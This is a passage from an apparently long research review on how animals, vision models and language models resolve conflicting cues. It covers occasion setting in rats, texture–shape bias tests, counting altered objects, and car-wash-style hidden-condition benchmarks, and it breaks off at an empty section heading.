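Psychologists met the difference between weighing and gating in studies of animal learning. In the *Rescorla–Wagner model* of 1972, each cue has an associative strength V, and the strengths of all the cues present add up to a prediction. After each trial, the strength of each cue present changes by

ΔV = αβ(λ − ΣV)

where λ is the strength that the outcome can support, ΣV is the current prediction and αβ sets the speed of learning. If a sound already predicts food perfectly, then ΣV equals λ and a light added to it gains no strength. Psychologists call this *blocking*, and it closely resembles gradient starvation. The rule is in fact gradient descent on squared error for a system that adds its cues.

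In *occasion setting*, by contrast, one cue determines what another cue means. Suppose a rat gets food after a light and a sound together, but none after the sound alone. Under the Rescorla–Wagner model, the rat comes to expect food because of the light. It may instead learn that the sound leads to food only when the light has come on. The rat would solve the task either way, so success does not reveal which structure it has learned, as *Loss of Hierarchical Control by Occasion Setters* points out. Fraser and Holland (2019), in *Occasion Setting*, review three kinds of experiment that can distinguish the two.

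The form of a rat's response can indicate which cue it is responding to, because rats tend to rear up at lights that predict food and jerk their heads at sounds that predict it. Holland (1986), in *Temporal determinants of occasion setting in feature-positive discriminations*, trained 32 rats in four groups, with the light always starting 15 seconds before the food. In the two groups where the light and sound began together, the rats learned the task but made few head jerks. In the group where both cues lasted the full 15 seconds, rats reared in 37% of observations when both were present and in 4% when they heard the sound alone, so they were responding to the light.

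In the other two groups, the light began ten seconds before the sound. These rats responded to the sound by jerking their heads when the light had come first, but almost never when the sound came alone.

Another test changes what the light predicts by itself. If the rat expects food because of the light, repeatedly showing the light without food should weaken its response to the light and sound together. This happened when the cues had begun together in training, but when the light had come first, it still affected the response to the sound. In the opposite arrangement, rats first learned that a light cancelled the food that normally followed a sound, and experimenters then paired the light with food. If the cues had begun together in training, the rats now responded more to the pair than to either cue alone. If the light had come first, it still suppressed their response to the sound, even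 though the light alone now made them expect food.

The third test combines the light with a new cue. If the light's strength adds to that of another cue, it should do so with any cue that predicts the same food. Occasion setters generally had no effect on cues the animals had learned about separately, though they often affected cues from other occasion-setting tasks. So a system that has learned to disregard a traffic light when an officer's signal conflicts with it may not do the same for a lane marking.

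Rats can also learn a task that no sum can represent. In *negative patterning*, the light and the sound each lead to food when presented alone, but not when presented together. The light thus reverses what the sound means, as in the reversal above. Fraser and Holland describe the task as notoriously hard when the cues begin together, but rats learned it well when the light came first.

People can learn a further level. *Ambiguity drives higher-order Pavlovian learning* (Zbozinek, Perez and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in which one cue determined whether a second cue would change the meaning of a third. A model with all three levels fitted people's expectations better than simpler models did. Traffic rules have a similar structure, since a traffic light overrides a give-way sign and an officer overrides the light.

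A *configural* cue could also explain these results. An animal might treat the light and sound together as a separate cue with its own strength. In a reversal, a sum that included this cue would give the same result as the product. Bonardi, Bartle and Jennings (2012), in *US specificity of occasion setting*, found effects in rats that simple addition could not explain, but psychologists still disagree about whether the underlying structure is a gate or a configural cue. The three tests are also not perfectly consistent. Pigeons have shown occasion setting with cues that begin together, and in some experiments presenting the first cue alone did weaken its effect.

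The conditions for occasion setting resemble what the loss arithmetic implies about training data. Rats needed trials where the light changed what followed the sound. They generally did not learn when every sound came with the light, or when food was equally likely with and without it. However, they saw the light far more often than a driving system would see an officer in ordinary traffic. In Holland's experiment, the light was present on half the trials at first and on a quarter later, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the officer.

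## What do images with conflicting cues reveal about vision models?

Training tends to favour cues that are reliable and easy to extract. Researchers have looked for the effects of this in trained vision models by showing them images in which two cues point to different answers. Some images combine the shape of one object with the surface of another. Others show a familiar object with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs. Only the altered objects have a right answer, so they come closer to testing what a model does when the usual signal is overridden.

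### The texture–shape test

The best-known images of this kind include a cat with the skin of an elephant. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made them for *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* to test whether image classifiers recognise objects by shape or by texture. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 photographs of textures, such as fur or a mass of bottles, spread evenly over 16 classes. They used only photographs that four standard networks classified correctly.

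The researchers then combined objects and textures using style transfer, a technique that redraws one image with the surface appearance of another. They made five images for each of the 256 pairings of a shape class with a texture class, or 1,280 in all. Shape and texture conflict in 1,200 of these images, and the other 80 have the same class for both.

The networks had learned from ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and the researchers mapped their answers to the 16 classes. Ten people also saw each image for a fraction of a second and clicked on one of 16 icons. The measure is

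shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

If a network gives the shape's class for 200 images, the texture's class for 600 and some other class for 400, its shape bias is 200 / 800, or 25%, because the calculation excludes the 400 other answers.

People had a shape bias of 95.9%. All four networks relied more on texture, with shape biases of 17.2% for VGG-16, 22.1% for ResNet-50, 31.2% for GoogLeNet and 42.9% for AlexNet.

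To test whether the training data were responsible, Geirhos and colleagues redrew every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images had a shape bias of 81%, so the same architecture can learn either preference. But its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% after standard training. Training on both sets, and then on the ordinary photographs alone, raised accuracy to 76.7%.

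### Problems with the images and the score

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the test on three grounds. The texture cue also carries colour and pieces of outline. Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture takes up more of the image than the shape. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have made them more likely to choose by shape.

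Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, tested whether people can recognise the cues by asking 22 people to name both the shape and the texture in the original images. They named the shape correctly 78% of the time, but the texture only 42% of the time. They also agreed with one another much less about texture (Fleiss' kappa of 0.29) than about shape (0.73), where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. People may therefore prefer shape partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

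The images also don't fully separate the cues. Across classes, networks' accuracy on the shape cue correlated with their accuracy on edge drawings but not on silhouettes, so the images convey local contours better than overall shape. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with these measures of shape, which suggests that the textures contained some outline information.

The score also doesn't measure how often a network identifies either cue. A network that identifies the shape in 80% of images and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias as one that identifies them in 8% and 2%, although the first uses both cues far more. Another problem is that the score considers only a short list of classes. If a network's first answer is "rabbit" and its second is "cat", a list without rabbits changes the answer to "cat". With all classes allowed, the networks that Kim and colleagues tested put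 the shape's class first in 4% of images and the texture's class first in 21%. With the short list, these figures rose to 20% and 30%, so half of the answers still matched neither cue.

### A replacement that changes the rankings

Kim and colleagues' replacement, REFINED-BIAS, has 6,000 images in 20 classes. Ten classes, such as clocks and hourglasses, have a distinctive shape, and the other ten, such as strawberries and brain coral, have a distinctive texture. Each test image contains only one cue. To make the shape images, the researchers cut out the object, blurred its interior and drew the remaining contours in white on black. To make the texture images, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. In a study with 66 people, accuracy was 99% for shape and 87% for texture.

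The new score looks at where the correct class comes in the network's ranking of all the classes. A correct first answer scores 1, a correct second answer 1/2, and a correct hundredth answer 1/100. The averages over the shape images and over the texture images are the network's shape sensitivity and texture sensitivity, and

shape preference = shape sensitivity / (shape sensitivity + texture sensitivity)

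The table gives some of the results. The preferences in the last column follow from the two sensitivities.

| Network | Shape bias, original images | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity | Shape preference, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 0.22 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| ResNet-50, ordinary and restyled images | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| The same, then ordinary images only | 0.23 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
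| ResNet-50, blended training images | 0.21 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 0.74 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| AlexNet | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

Adversarial training makes tiny changes to the training images to mislead the network. In the original test, the adversarially trained network in the table looks strongly biased towards shape, but it is worse than the standard network at recognising pure shapes. The network trained on blended images looks slightly less shape-biased than the standard one, yet its shape sensitivity is much higher. The ranking of AlexNet and VGG-16 also reverses between the two measures.

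The new measure also removes a contradiction. In the original test, more accurate networks leaned towards texture when researchers varied the training of one architecture, but towards shape when they varied the architecture. With the new images, more accurate networks had a stronger shape preference in both comparisons.

The second and third rows are the most relevant to overrides. The final round of training on ordinary photographs lowered the shape bias from 0.37 to 0.23, almost back to the level after standard training. But shape sensitivity fell only from 0.73 to 0.68, still well above the standard 0.56. The network kept most of its improved ability to recognise shapes but lost nearly all of its increased tendency to follow shape when cues conflict. This is a single network, but the pattern fits Park and colleagues' finding that further training with predictive textures undid earlier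 gains on conflicting images.

REFINED-BIAS has weaknesses too. Kim and colleagues validated it partly by checking that training methods had the effects they expected, for example that adversarial training should favour neither cue. This makes the argument somewhat circular, because they judge the original test to fail partly because its results contradict the same expectations. The results also depend on the choice of classes. With classes that had no distinctive shape or texture, none of the four kinds of training that should favour shape had a significant effect. Because no image contains conflicting cues, the new test measures how well a network can use each cue alone, not which cue it follows when they disagree.

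### Preference is not reliance

A network may follow texture when cues conflict and still depend mainly on shape in ordinary photographs. To measure this dependence, Burgert and colleagues disrupted one cue at a time in 800 photographs and recorded how much accuracy remained. To disrupt shape, they cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces, using a 3 × 3 grid for overall shape and a 6 × 6 grid for local shape. To reduce texture, they applied a filter that smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges. Twenty people did the same task, choosing from written class names instead of icons.

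| Cue disrupted | People | ResNet-50, standard training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall shape | 97% | 83% | 94% | 96% |
| Local shape | 76% | 28% | 62% | 76% |
| Texture | 98% | 80% | 87% | 95% |
| Colour | 100% | 92% | 95% | 98% |

The percentages are shares of each model's accuracy on the intact images. CLIP is trained to match images with captions. The standard ResNet-50, which had looked texture-biased in the conflict test, lost far more accuracy when local shape was missing than when texture was missing. The cues that networks relied on also depended on the subject of the images. Networks trained on aerial and satellite images relied more on texture, and those trained on medical images relied more on colour.

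Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the two kinds of damage may not be equally severe. Shuffling 36 pieces of a photograph could simply destroy more information about what it shows than smoothing does. They therefore built a common scale of damage, which works as follows:

1. A fixed program describes each image by its patterns at several scales in 21 overlapping regions. No neural network is involved.
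2. A statistical method finds the combinations of these features that best separate the 16 classes in the undamaged images.
3. For any set of images, J is the scatter between classes divided by the scatter within them. It is high when images of the same class lie close together and far from other classes.
4. The researchers place the damaged images in the same space and compute the *Semantic Degradation Index*, SDI = 1 − J_damaged / J_intact.

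For example, if damage reduces J from 4 to 3, the index is 0.25. The researchers blurred images to suppress texture and bent them along a grid to suppress shape, each at many strengths. At similar values of the index, all five convolutional networks kept less accuracy after blurring than after bending, which reverses Burgert and colleagues' conclusion.

Jiang and colleagues give full figures for only one pair of blurring and bending settings, which are not matched on the index. The gap between blurring and bending is modest at these settings. The five convolutional networks kept an average of 68.3% of their accuracy after blurring and 72.3% after bending, though one of them, EfficientNet, kept slightly more after blurring. Five transformers kept an average of 83.6% after blurring and 84.2% after bending.

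The new result is not conclusive either. Blurring also softens edges, so some of the loss may come from damage to shape. Burgert and colleagues found that this kind of blur preserved 66% of a combined measure of shape, while their edge-preserving filter preserved 80%. The common scale also depends on the program that describes the images. If bending affects that program more than it affects a neural network, the two kinds of damage are not equal at the same index value. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations, models and features they tested.

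For overrides, the difference between preferring a cue and relying on it matters more than which cue wins. A good driving system relies heavily on traffic lights, but so does one that misses every override, so suppressing the lights cannot distinguish the two systems.

### Familiar objects with one detail changed

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. They altered images of familiar things, such as by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a row to a chessboard, and asked the models to count the stripes or rows. The usual cue is the model's knowledge of the normal number, and the conflicting cue is what the image shows.

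Five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered images correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual number or another answer that the researchers had predicted. Average accuracy was 11.4% without the optical illusions, where guessing on the yes-or-no questions gives about 50%. On 91 animals with an extra leg, the models were right 2.12% of the time.

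The researchers also asked the models directly, "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", and asked similar questions about the other subjects. The models answered "no" for 25.1% of the altered images and for none of the originals, which gives a selectivity of 0.25.

Missing visual information does not seem to explain the result. Vo and colleagues trained a probe on the models' vision encoders, the parts that turn an image into internal activity, and it identified the number of legs correctly 95.26% of the time. As in the car-wash questions, the information was present but did not determine the answer. However, traces of the image editing may have helped the probe.

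Removing the background raised average accuracy by 21 points, to 38.1%, which suggests that familiar surroundings encourage the usual answer. Models also make such errors when the expected answer comes from a pattern in the image rather than from knowledge of the world. In one task, the researchers drew a grid of cells in a regular pattern and changed a single cell. The models were right about that cell 22.4% of the time, and 56% of their wrong answers fitted the pattern of the surrounding cells.

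Telling the models to double-check or to rely only on the image helped very little, nor did examples of other altered objects help much. Longer reasoning raised accuracy to about 40% on a subset of the questions, but beyond that point accuracy fell as reasoning grew longer. GPT-5 and Grok-4 had similar problems. Some of the tasks were also hard for people, whose accuracy under time limits ranged from about 45% to 96%.

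### Newer models still report the usual number

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tried to separate bias from difficulty in counting. They made 554 pairs of images that differ in one count, such as a car with four wheels and the same car with six, and kept most counts small. The majority vote of 25 people per image was correct for 98.9% of the ordinary images and 97.5% of the altered ones. A typical individual would probably do somewhat worse than the majority.

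Sixteen models, most of them from 2026, averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary images and 49.5% on the altered ones. They gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11.4%, so the usual number made up 77% of their errors. If the models simply could not count, their errors should have been spread more evenly across the wrong numbers.

The paired images allow a rough estimate of selectivity. The models gave the altered count for 49.5% of altered images and for at most 8.4% of ordinary images, since they answered the other 91.6% correctly. Subtracting the second rate from the first puts their selectivity between 0.41 and 0.50, compared with at least 0.96 for the human majority.

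High accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict high accuracy on altered ones. Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on ordinary images, at 96.9%, but scored only 47.5% on altered ones. Two open-weight models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, scored 64.6% and 62.1% on the altered images. Within most model families, larger models did better.

Models failed to detect missing parts more often than added ones. They gave the usual number for 64–67% of images with a part removed and 22–36% of images with a part added. A similar weakness could make a system slow to detect that an officer has left, though these images do not test that.

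Alzahrani and colleagues tried four ways of helping the models:

| Change | Models tested | Gain in accuracy on altered images |
|---|---|---|
| Blur everything except the parts to be counted | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Warn that images may be altered and say to count only what is visible | 16 | 4.3 points |
| Let the model reason before answering | 4 | 3.8 points |
| Increase the model's attention to the parts to be counted | 14 | 3.3 points |

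They conclude that models recognise the object, recall its usual number and underuse the evidence in the image. The errors fit this explanation, but the interventions support it only weakly because most errors remain after each one. The last figure is also optimistic because the researchers kept the best of twelve settings for each model. The reasoning test excluded the two closed models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, so they may do better when they can think before answering.

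The warning is the most relevant of the four to overrides because it states which cue should win, but average accuracy still reached only 53.8%. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) reports that extra views of the relevant part of an image help some models, but several others still give the usual answer. Examples in the prompt may be more useful than Vo and colleagues found. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) reports that, on tasks that include counting animals' legs, such examples can help models go against what they learned in training.

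### Which cue should have won?

A shape bias of 22% measures a preference for texture over shape, not an error rate. Nothing in the texture–shape images indicates which cue should take priority, so a network that calls the cat with elephant skin an elephant has not missed an override. Geirhos and colleagues also told their participants that there was no right or wrong answer.

The researchers also told two further groups of ten people which cue to use. Those told to ignore texture answered almost exactly as people did without such instructions. Those told to ignore shape and name the texture still showed a substantial shape bias. They seem to have missed the override, following habit instead of the explicit instruction. But people in Kim and colleagues' study could identify only 42% of the textures, so some of the errors may have occurred because people didn't recognize the texture.

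Changing the wording of a prompt can also shift how much vision-language models rely on shape or texture. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) describes attempts to steer models this way, and some proved quite flexible.

The altered objects do have a right answer, so a model that answers "four" when asked how many legs a five-legged dog has is wrong. But as with Park and colleagues' textures, a model could do the whole task while ignoring the habitual cue, in this case by always counting. These tests can therefore show that a model gives the habitual answer despite the evidence in the image, but a perfect score would not show that it can switch between cues.

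*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) comes closer to requiring a model to switch between what it sees and what it remembers. It uses 469 recoloured objects, such as a blue strawberry, and asks either what colour this strawberry is here or what colour a strawberry usually is. The correct answers are blue and red, so a model that always relies on the image, or always on memory, will get one of them wrong. The study was designed to examine how models resolve the conflict internally, and its quantitative analyses include only cases in which the model answered both questions correctly, so they do not measure how often models miss an override. The test is also easier in one respect than the driver's task at the junction, because every question states which source to use, whereas the driver has to notice the officer without being asked.

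## Do language models obey a decisive condition or only weigh it?

In February 2026 a Mastodon user asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, according to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. This isn't stated in the question, so the model has to infer it from the purpose of the trip and let it override the short distance, which usually favours walking.

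A few days later, Wunderlich asked 53 models the question in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, requiring each to choose "drive" or "walk" and give a reason. Eleven correctly chose to drive on the first run. Over ten more runs per model, five were right every time and 33 were wrong every time. Of 10,000 people who answered the same question, 71.5% chose to drive, and only seven models did better.

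Some correct choices had nothing to do with the hidden condition. Perplexity's Sonar first chose driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In all ten repeat runs it gave the same argument but chose walking. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 pointed out that the car might have to be there for an automatic car wash, but still chose walking.

### Changing the distance

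One question at one distance cannot show whether a model obeys the hidden condition or only weighs it against the distance. In *The Model Says Walk*, Li and colleagues therefore asked about car washes at 14 distances, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so the researchers could read off exact probabilities. After each question they added a marker for the final answer and compared the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" as the next word. The score is

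s = ln P(walk) − ln P(drive)

A positive score favours walking. For the car wash, driving is right at every distance. As a control, the researchers asked the same models about going to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near and driving if it is far.

Under gating, the hidden condition switches the distance off. The car-wash score should then be negative everywhere and should not change with distance, which would appear on a graph as a flat line below zero. Under weighing, the condition is one more term in a sum:

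s(car wash) ≈ s(coffee shop) + δ

where δ is a negative constant. The car-wash curve should then have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but lie lower.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Prefers driving to coffee shop from | Prefers driving to car wash from | Correlation of the curves | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 10 km | 1 km | 0.97 | −10.1 |
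| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | 1 km | 200 m | 0.97 | −4.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | 3 km | 500 m | 0.80 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 5 km | 2 km | 0.96 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | 3 km | 1 km | 0.96 | −2.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | never | 3 km | 0.94 | −2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m | 0.92 | −2.5 |

None of the seven car-wash curves was flat. They correlated with the coffee-shop curves at 0.80 or more, and were lower by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 units of log-odds. For Qwen3-32B, the score at 10 metres fell by 3.5, from +8.4 for the coffee shop to +4.9 for the car wash. That is still a 99.3% preference for walking, which is the wrong answer. The researchers repeated the test with a petrol station and a tyre shop, and the correlation was again at least 0.80 for every model.

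In the main test, which put the car wash 100 metres away and worded the question in six ways, GPT-OSS-120B correctly preferred driving every time, while the other models always preferred walking. But its preference for driving to the car wash also changes with distance, so it does not treat the car wash as a decisive condition either. It differs from the others in how weakly it favours walking in general. Even with a coffee shop 10 metres away, its score of +0.9 gives driving a 29% chance, so a shift of 3 units towards driving is enough to change its answer. The same shift would leave Qwen3-32B at +5.4, still strongly in favour of walking.

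GPT-OSS-120B's correct answer is also fragile. In Wunderlich's test, the model chose driving in only one of ten runs. That test used different wording, put the car wash at 50 metres and asked for a written reason, and any of these differences could have changed the result.

A model might also treat the condition as decisive but usually assign a low probability that it applies. Its probability of walking to the car wash would then be its probability of walking to the coffee shop multiplied by 1 − P(override). Qwen3-32B still gives a 99.3% probability of walking to a car wash 10 metres away, so P(override) could be at most 0.7%. A value that small would hardly change the distance at which the model switches to driving. That distance fell from 5 km for the coffee shop to 2 km for the car wash, which weighing explains better.

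### How far the sweeps support weighing

The sweeps rule out complete gating more firmly than they establish a constant shift. Correlation doesn't depend on steepness, so a car-wash curve half as steep as the coffee-shop curve could still correlate with it perfectly. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves is 8.8 units at 10 metres but averages 4.9. The condition may both shift that model towards driving and reduce the influence of distance, which would be partial gating.

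The coffee-shop and car-wash questions also differ in wording, not just in the hidden condition. Words about cars might push a model towards "drive" even if it has not inferred that the car needs to be there. When Li and colleagues replaced parts of the car-wash question, hiding the distance or making it vaguer moved every model towards driving, as expected. Replacing the goal had smaller effects, in inconsistent directions. If the goal supplied the whole push towards driving, removing it should have moved the models reliably towards walking.

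The scores also measure an immediate preference, because the models could not reason in writing first. GPT-OSS-20B preferred walking to the coffee shop even at 100 km, which it would be unlikely to recommend after reasoning.

Perfect accuracy does not prove that a model has a gate, because a system that weighs cues can also get every answer right if one cue, like an officer's signal, has a very large weight. Two further sweeps, on six of the models, show this. One varied the price charged by a cheaper business that could not provide the service the user needed, and the other varied how far the user would have to carry a heavy purchase. The curves with and without the hidden condition still correlated, at between 0.51 and 0.94, but the condition shifted choices so much that five of the six models chose correctly at every price, and four at every distance.

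### Where models miss the condition

To find out how common the failure is, Li and colleagues built the Heuristic Override Benchmark, or HOB. It has 500 prompts, of which 142 are basic scenarios where a hidden condition overrides an obvious cue. The cue may be a short distance, a quick method, a low price or a business whose name sounds right. The hidden conditions are of five kinds:

- presence: an object has to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash
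- capability: the proposed means cannot do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot
- validity: a precondition does not hold, such as driving on a flat tyre
- scope: the business does not offer the service, such as tyre repair at a petrol station
- procedure: a required step or time window is missing, such as when a shop is closed

The researchers ran each prompt ten times on 14 models from the first half of 2026 or earlier. On the 142 basic scenarios, accuracy averaged 84.2% and ranged from 70.6% for GPT-OSS-120B to 93.5% for Kimi K2.5. Presence conditions were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. Average accuracy on them was 61.5%, while the averages for the other four kinds ranged from 81.7% to 93.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 60.6% on presence conditions, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29.4%.

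HOB pairs presence conditions with only two kinds of obvious cue, short distances and quick methods, so part of the difficulty of these conditions may come from the cues. Short distances were the hardest kind of cue, with an average accuracy of 74.0%.

Tang (2026) found a similar weakness using the *BrainBench* benchmark. One of its 20 categories consists of questions like the car-wash one, such as whether to walk or sail to a repair dock 100 metres along the shore to have a boat repaired. The eight models averaged 40.0% in this category, tied for the lowest of any category. GPT-4o scored 0% and Claude Opus 4.6 about 73%. The best model overall, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, scored 80.3% across all 100 questions. However, each category has only five questions, and Tang did not test people on the benchmark.

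HOB also varies the strength of the habitual cue. In the car-wash scenario, for example, the car wash is 50 metres from the front door in the strong version, a ten-minute walk away in the medium version and about two miles away in the weak version. Across 19 scenarios, average accuracy rose from 70.0% with a strong cue to 76.1% with a medium one and 84.3% with a weak one.

This looks like weighing, but it is weaker evidence than the sweeps. Most people would drive two miles anyway, so the weak version may contain no cue conflict. Accuracy would also rise with distance if a model always obeyed the condition when it detected it, but detected it only half the time. In the other half of the cases, the model would follow the habitual cue, which gives the right answer at longer distances.

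### Why accuracy on override cases flatters a cautious model

Li and colleagues test cases in pairs because a model that always recommends driving would get the car-wash question right. The pairs also show how misleading accuracy is when it is measured only on override cases.

Let a be the rate at which a model chooses the override's action when the condition applies, and f the rate at which it chooses the same action when the condition does not apply. The rate of missed overrides is then 1 − a, and f is the rate of false overrides. Li and colleagues call these errors under-activation and over-activation. Selectivity is a − f. *Paired accuracy* is the average of the model's accuracy in the two versions:

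paired accuracy = ½ × [a + (1 − f)] = ½ × (1 + selectivity)

If researchers test only cases where the condition applies, they measure a. Subtracting paired accuracy from it gives

a − ½ × [a + (1 − f)] = ½ × [f − (1 − a)]

The ordinary score is therefore too high by half the amount by which the rate of false overrides exceeds the rate of missed ones. A model that always chooses the cautious action scores 100% on override cases, but its paired accuracy is 50%, the same as guessing. The two scores agree when a model makes both errors equally often, and the ordinary score is too low when missed overrides are more common.

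HOB includes versions without the condition, and average accuracy on these was only 73.9%. But these versions often differ from the originals in several ways. In the car-wash example, the rewritten version changes the errand to buying a gift card but also adds a friend's birthday and drops a road trip. When the researchers checked 100 of these pairs, only four met their later standard for a minimal change. An automatic grader that knew the hidden condition scored the answers, which also makes these results less reliable.

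### One hundred matched pairs

For CORE-100, their second benchmark, Li and colleagues wrote two versions of each scenario, which differ in length by an average of 0.25 words. In one scenario, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the reason not to carry the item. Five people judged each version. The researchers kept a scenario only if at least four of the five agreed on the action in each version and two other people agreed that only the intended fact had changed. This left 100 of the 141 candidates.

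In July 2026, the researchers tested ten models. They sampled each prompt seven times and had the model choose between two labelled options. The last column of the table covers only the 16 scenarios with a presence condition.

| Model | Override's action when condition applies | Override's action when it does not | Selectivity | Paired accuracy | Presence scenarios: override's action when condition applies |
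|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 93.8% | 96% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 92.1% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 91.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 90.8% | 100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 98.7% | 19.2% | 0.795 | 89.7% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 85.7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-32B | 90.1% | 24.9% | 0.653 | 82.6% | 60% |
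| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 81.9% | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 80.5% | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 70.5% | 28% |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | 93.3% | – |

All ten models wrongly applied the override more often than they missed it, so accuracy on override cases alone overstated how well they performed. The gap was largest for GPT-5.4, at 11.1 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 never missed an override but ranked only fourth in paired accuracy, because it also chose the override's action in 18.4% of the cases where the condition did not apply.

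These errors are mostly consistent. Li and colleagues took each model's most common answer to each version of a scenario. Claude Opus 4.6 switched correctly in 81 scenarios and chose the override's action in both versions of the other 19. Llama 4 Scout switched correctly in 41, chose the override's action in both versions of 39, and followed the habitual cue in both versions of 19. Across all models, there was only one switch in the wrong direction.

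Nine of the ten models were less selective than the human raters. However, the uncertainty ranges for DeepSeek V4 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the raters' score of 0.867, so the test does not clearly separate these four models from people. The human score is also optimistic, because the researchers used the same judgements to decide which scenarios to keep. In Wunderlich's survey, where nobody chose the question because people agreed on its answer, more than a quarter of people chose to walk.

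In an exploratory breakdown by kind of condition, presence conditions were again the main source of missed overrides. The models chose the override's action in 72.9% of these cases, compared with 92% to nearly 100% for the other kinds. When asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car, they recommended driving only 46% of the time. False overrides were spread more evenly, at 19% to 28% for every kind of condition. By July 2026, the strongest models had largely stopped missing the car-wash type of condition, although the viral question may have been in their training data. They still often applied conditions that were absent.

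The error a model makes more often also depends on the test. On HOB, GPT-OSS-120B was right in 70.6% of cases where the condition applied and 87.2% of cases where it did not, which suggests that it tends to miss overrides. On the matched pairs, it was right in 87.4% of cases where the condition applied and 76.3% where it did not, which suggests that it tends to apply overrides when it should not. The matched pairs deserve more trust because people validated them and a fixed program read the answers, but the disagreement is one reason not to treat either tendency as a fixed trait of a model.

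Selectivity does not show whether a model gates or weighs, because a large enough weight would also produce a perfect score. Only two models, Qwen3-32B and GPT-OSS-120B, appear in both the sweeps and the matched pairs, and neither is among the most selective. The most selective models in the table might gate, or they might weigh the condition more heavily.

### What changes when the prompt states the condition

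Li and colleagues added a clause to 97 of the scenarios to test whether models missed overrides because they failed to identify the condition or because they gave it too little weight. The clause stated the fact behind the condition, for example that the couch is far too heavy to carry, without giving the answer. In a control version, they added an irrelevant clause of similar length, such as one about the couch's grey cover.

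Compared with the irrelevant clause, the relevant one raised Llama 4 Scout's accuracy from 80.6% to 96.7%, GPT-OSS-120B's from 86.0% to 98.4% and GPT-5.4's from 90.4% to 97.0%. The irrelevant clause made almost no difference by itself. Most missed overrides in these scenarios therefore disappear when the model no longer has to infer the condition. The models may still be weighing the stated condition rather than obeying it, since an explicit sentence might carry more weight than an inference.

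Language models can choose wrongly even when the prompt states the decisive condition. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested four models on 500 everyday questions, each with two options and the decisive constraint included in the prompt. In results from July 2026, Gemini chose wrongly in 3.6% of cases, GPT in 8.8%, Claude in 16.2% and DeepSeek-chat in 36.4%. At least one of the four failed on 211 of the questions, and the failures covered nine of the ten constraint types.

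Evidence from inside the models is harder to interpret. In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li and colleagues also compared their probes' readings of the hidden condition with how strongly each model preferred the right answer. The rank correlation was only 0.13 for Qwen3-14B and 0.22 for GPT-OSS-20B, where 1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly.

One result does not fit simple weighing. Copying in activity from a prompt that stated the condition moved Qwen3-14B's preference by 6.4 units where the condition applied, but by only 0.84 units where it did not. If the copied activity merely added a fixed push towards the cautious action, the effect should have been at least as large in the second group, which lacked the condition to begin with. Something else in the prompt seems to affect how the model uses the condition, although Qwen3-14B still preferred walking in every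 wording of the car-wash question.

### Pointing out a problem and carrying on

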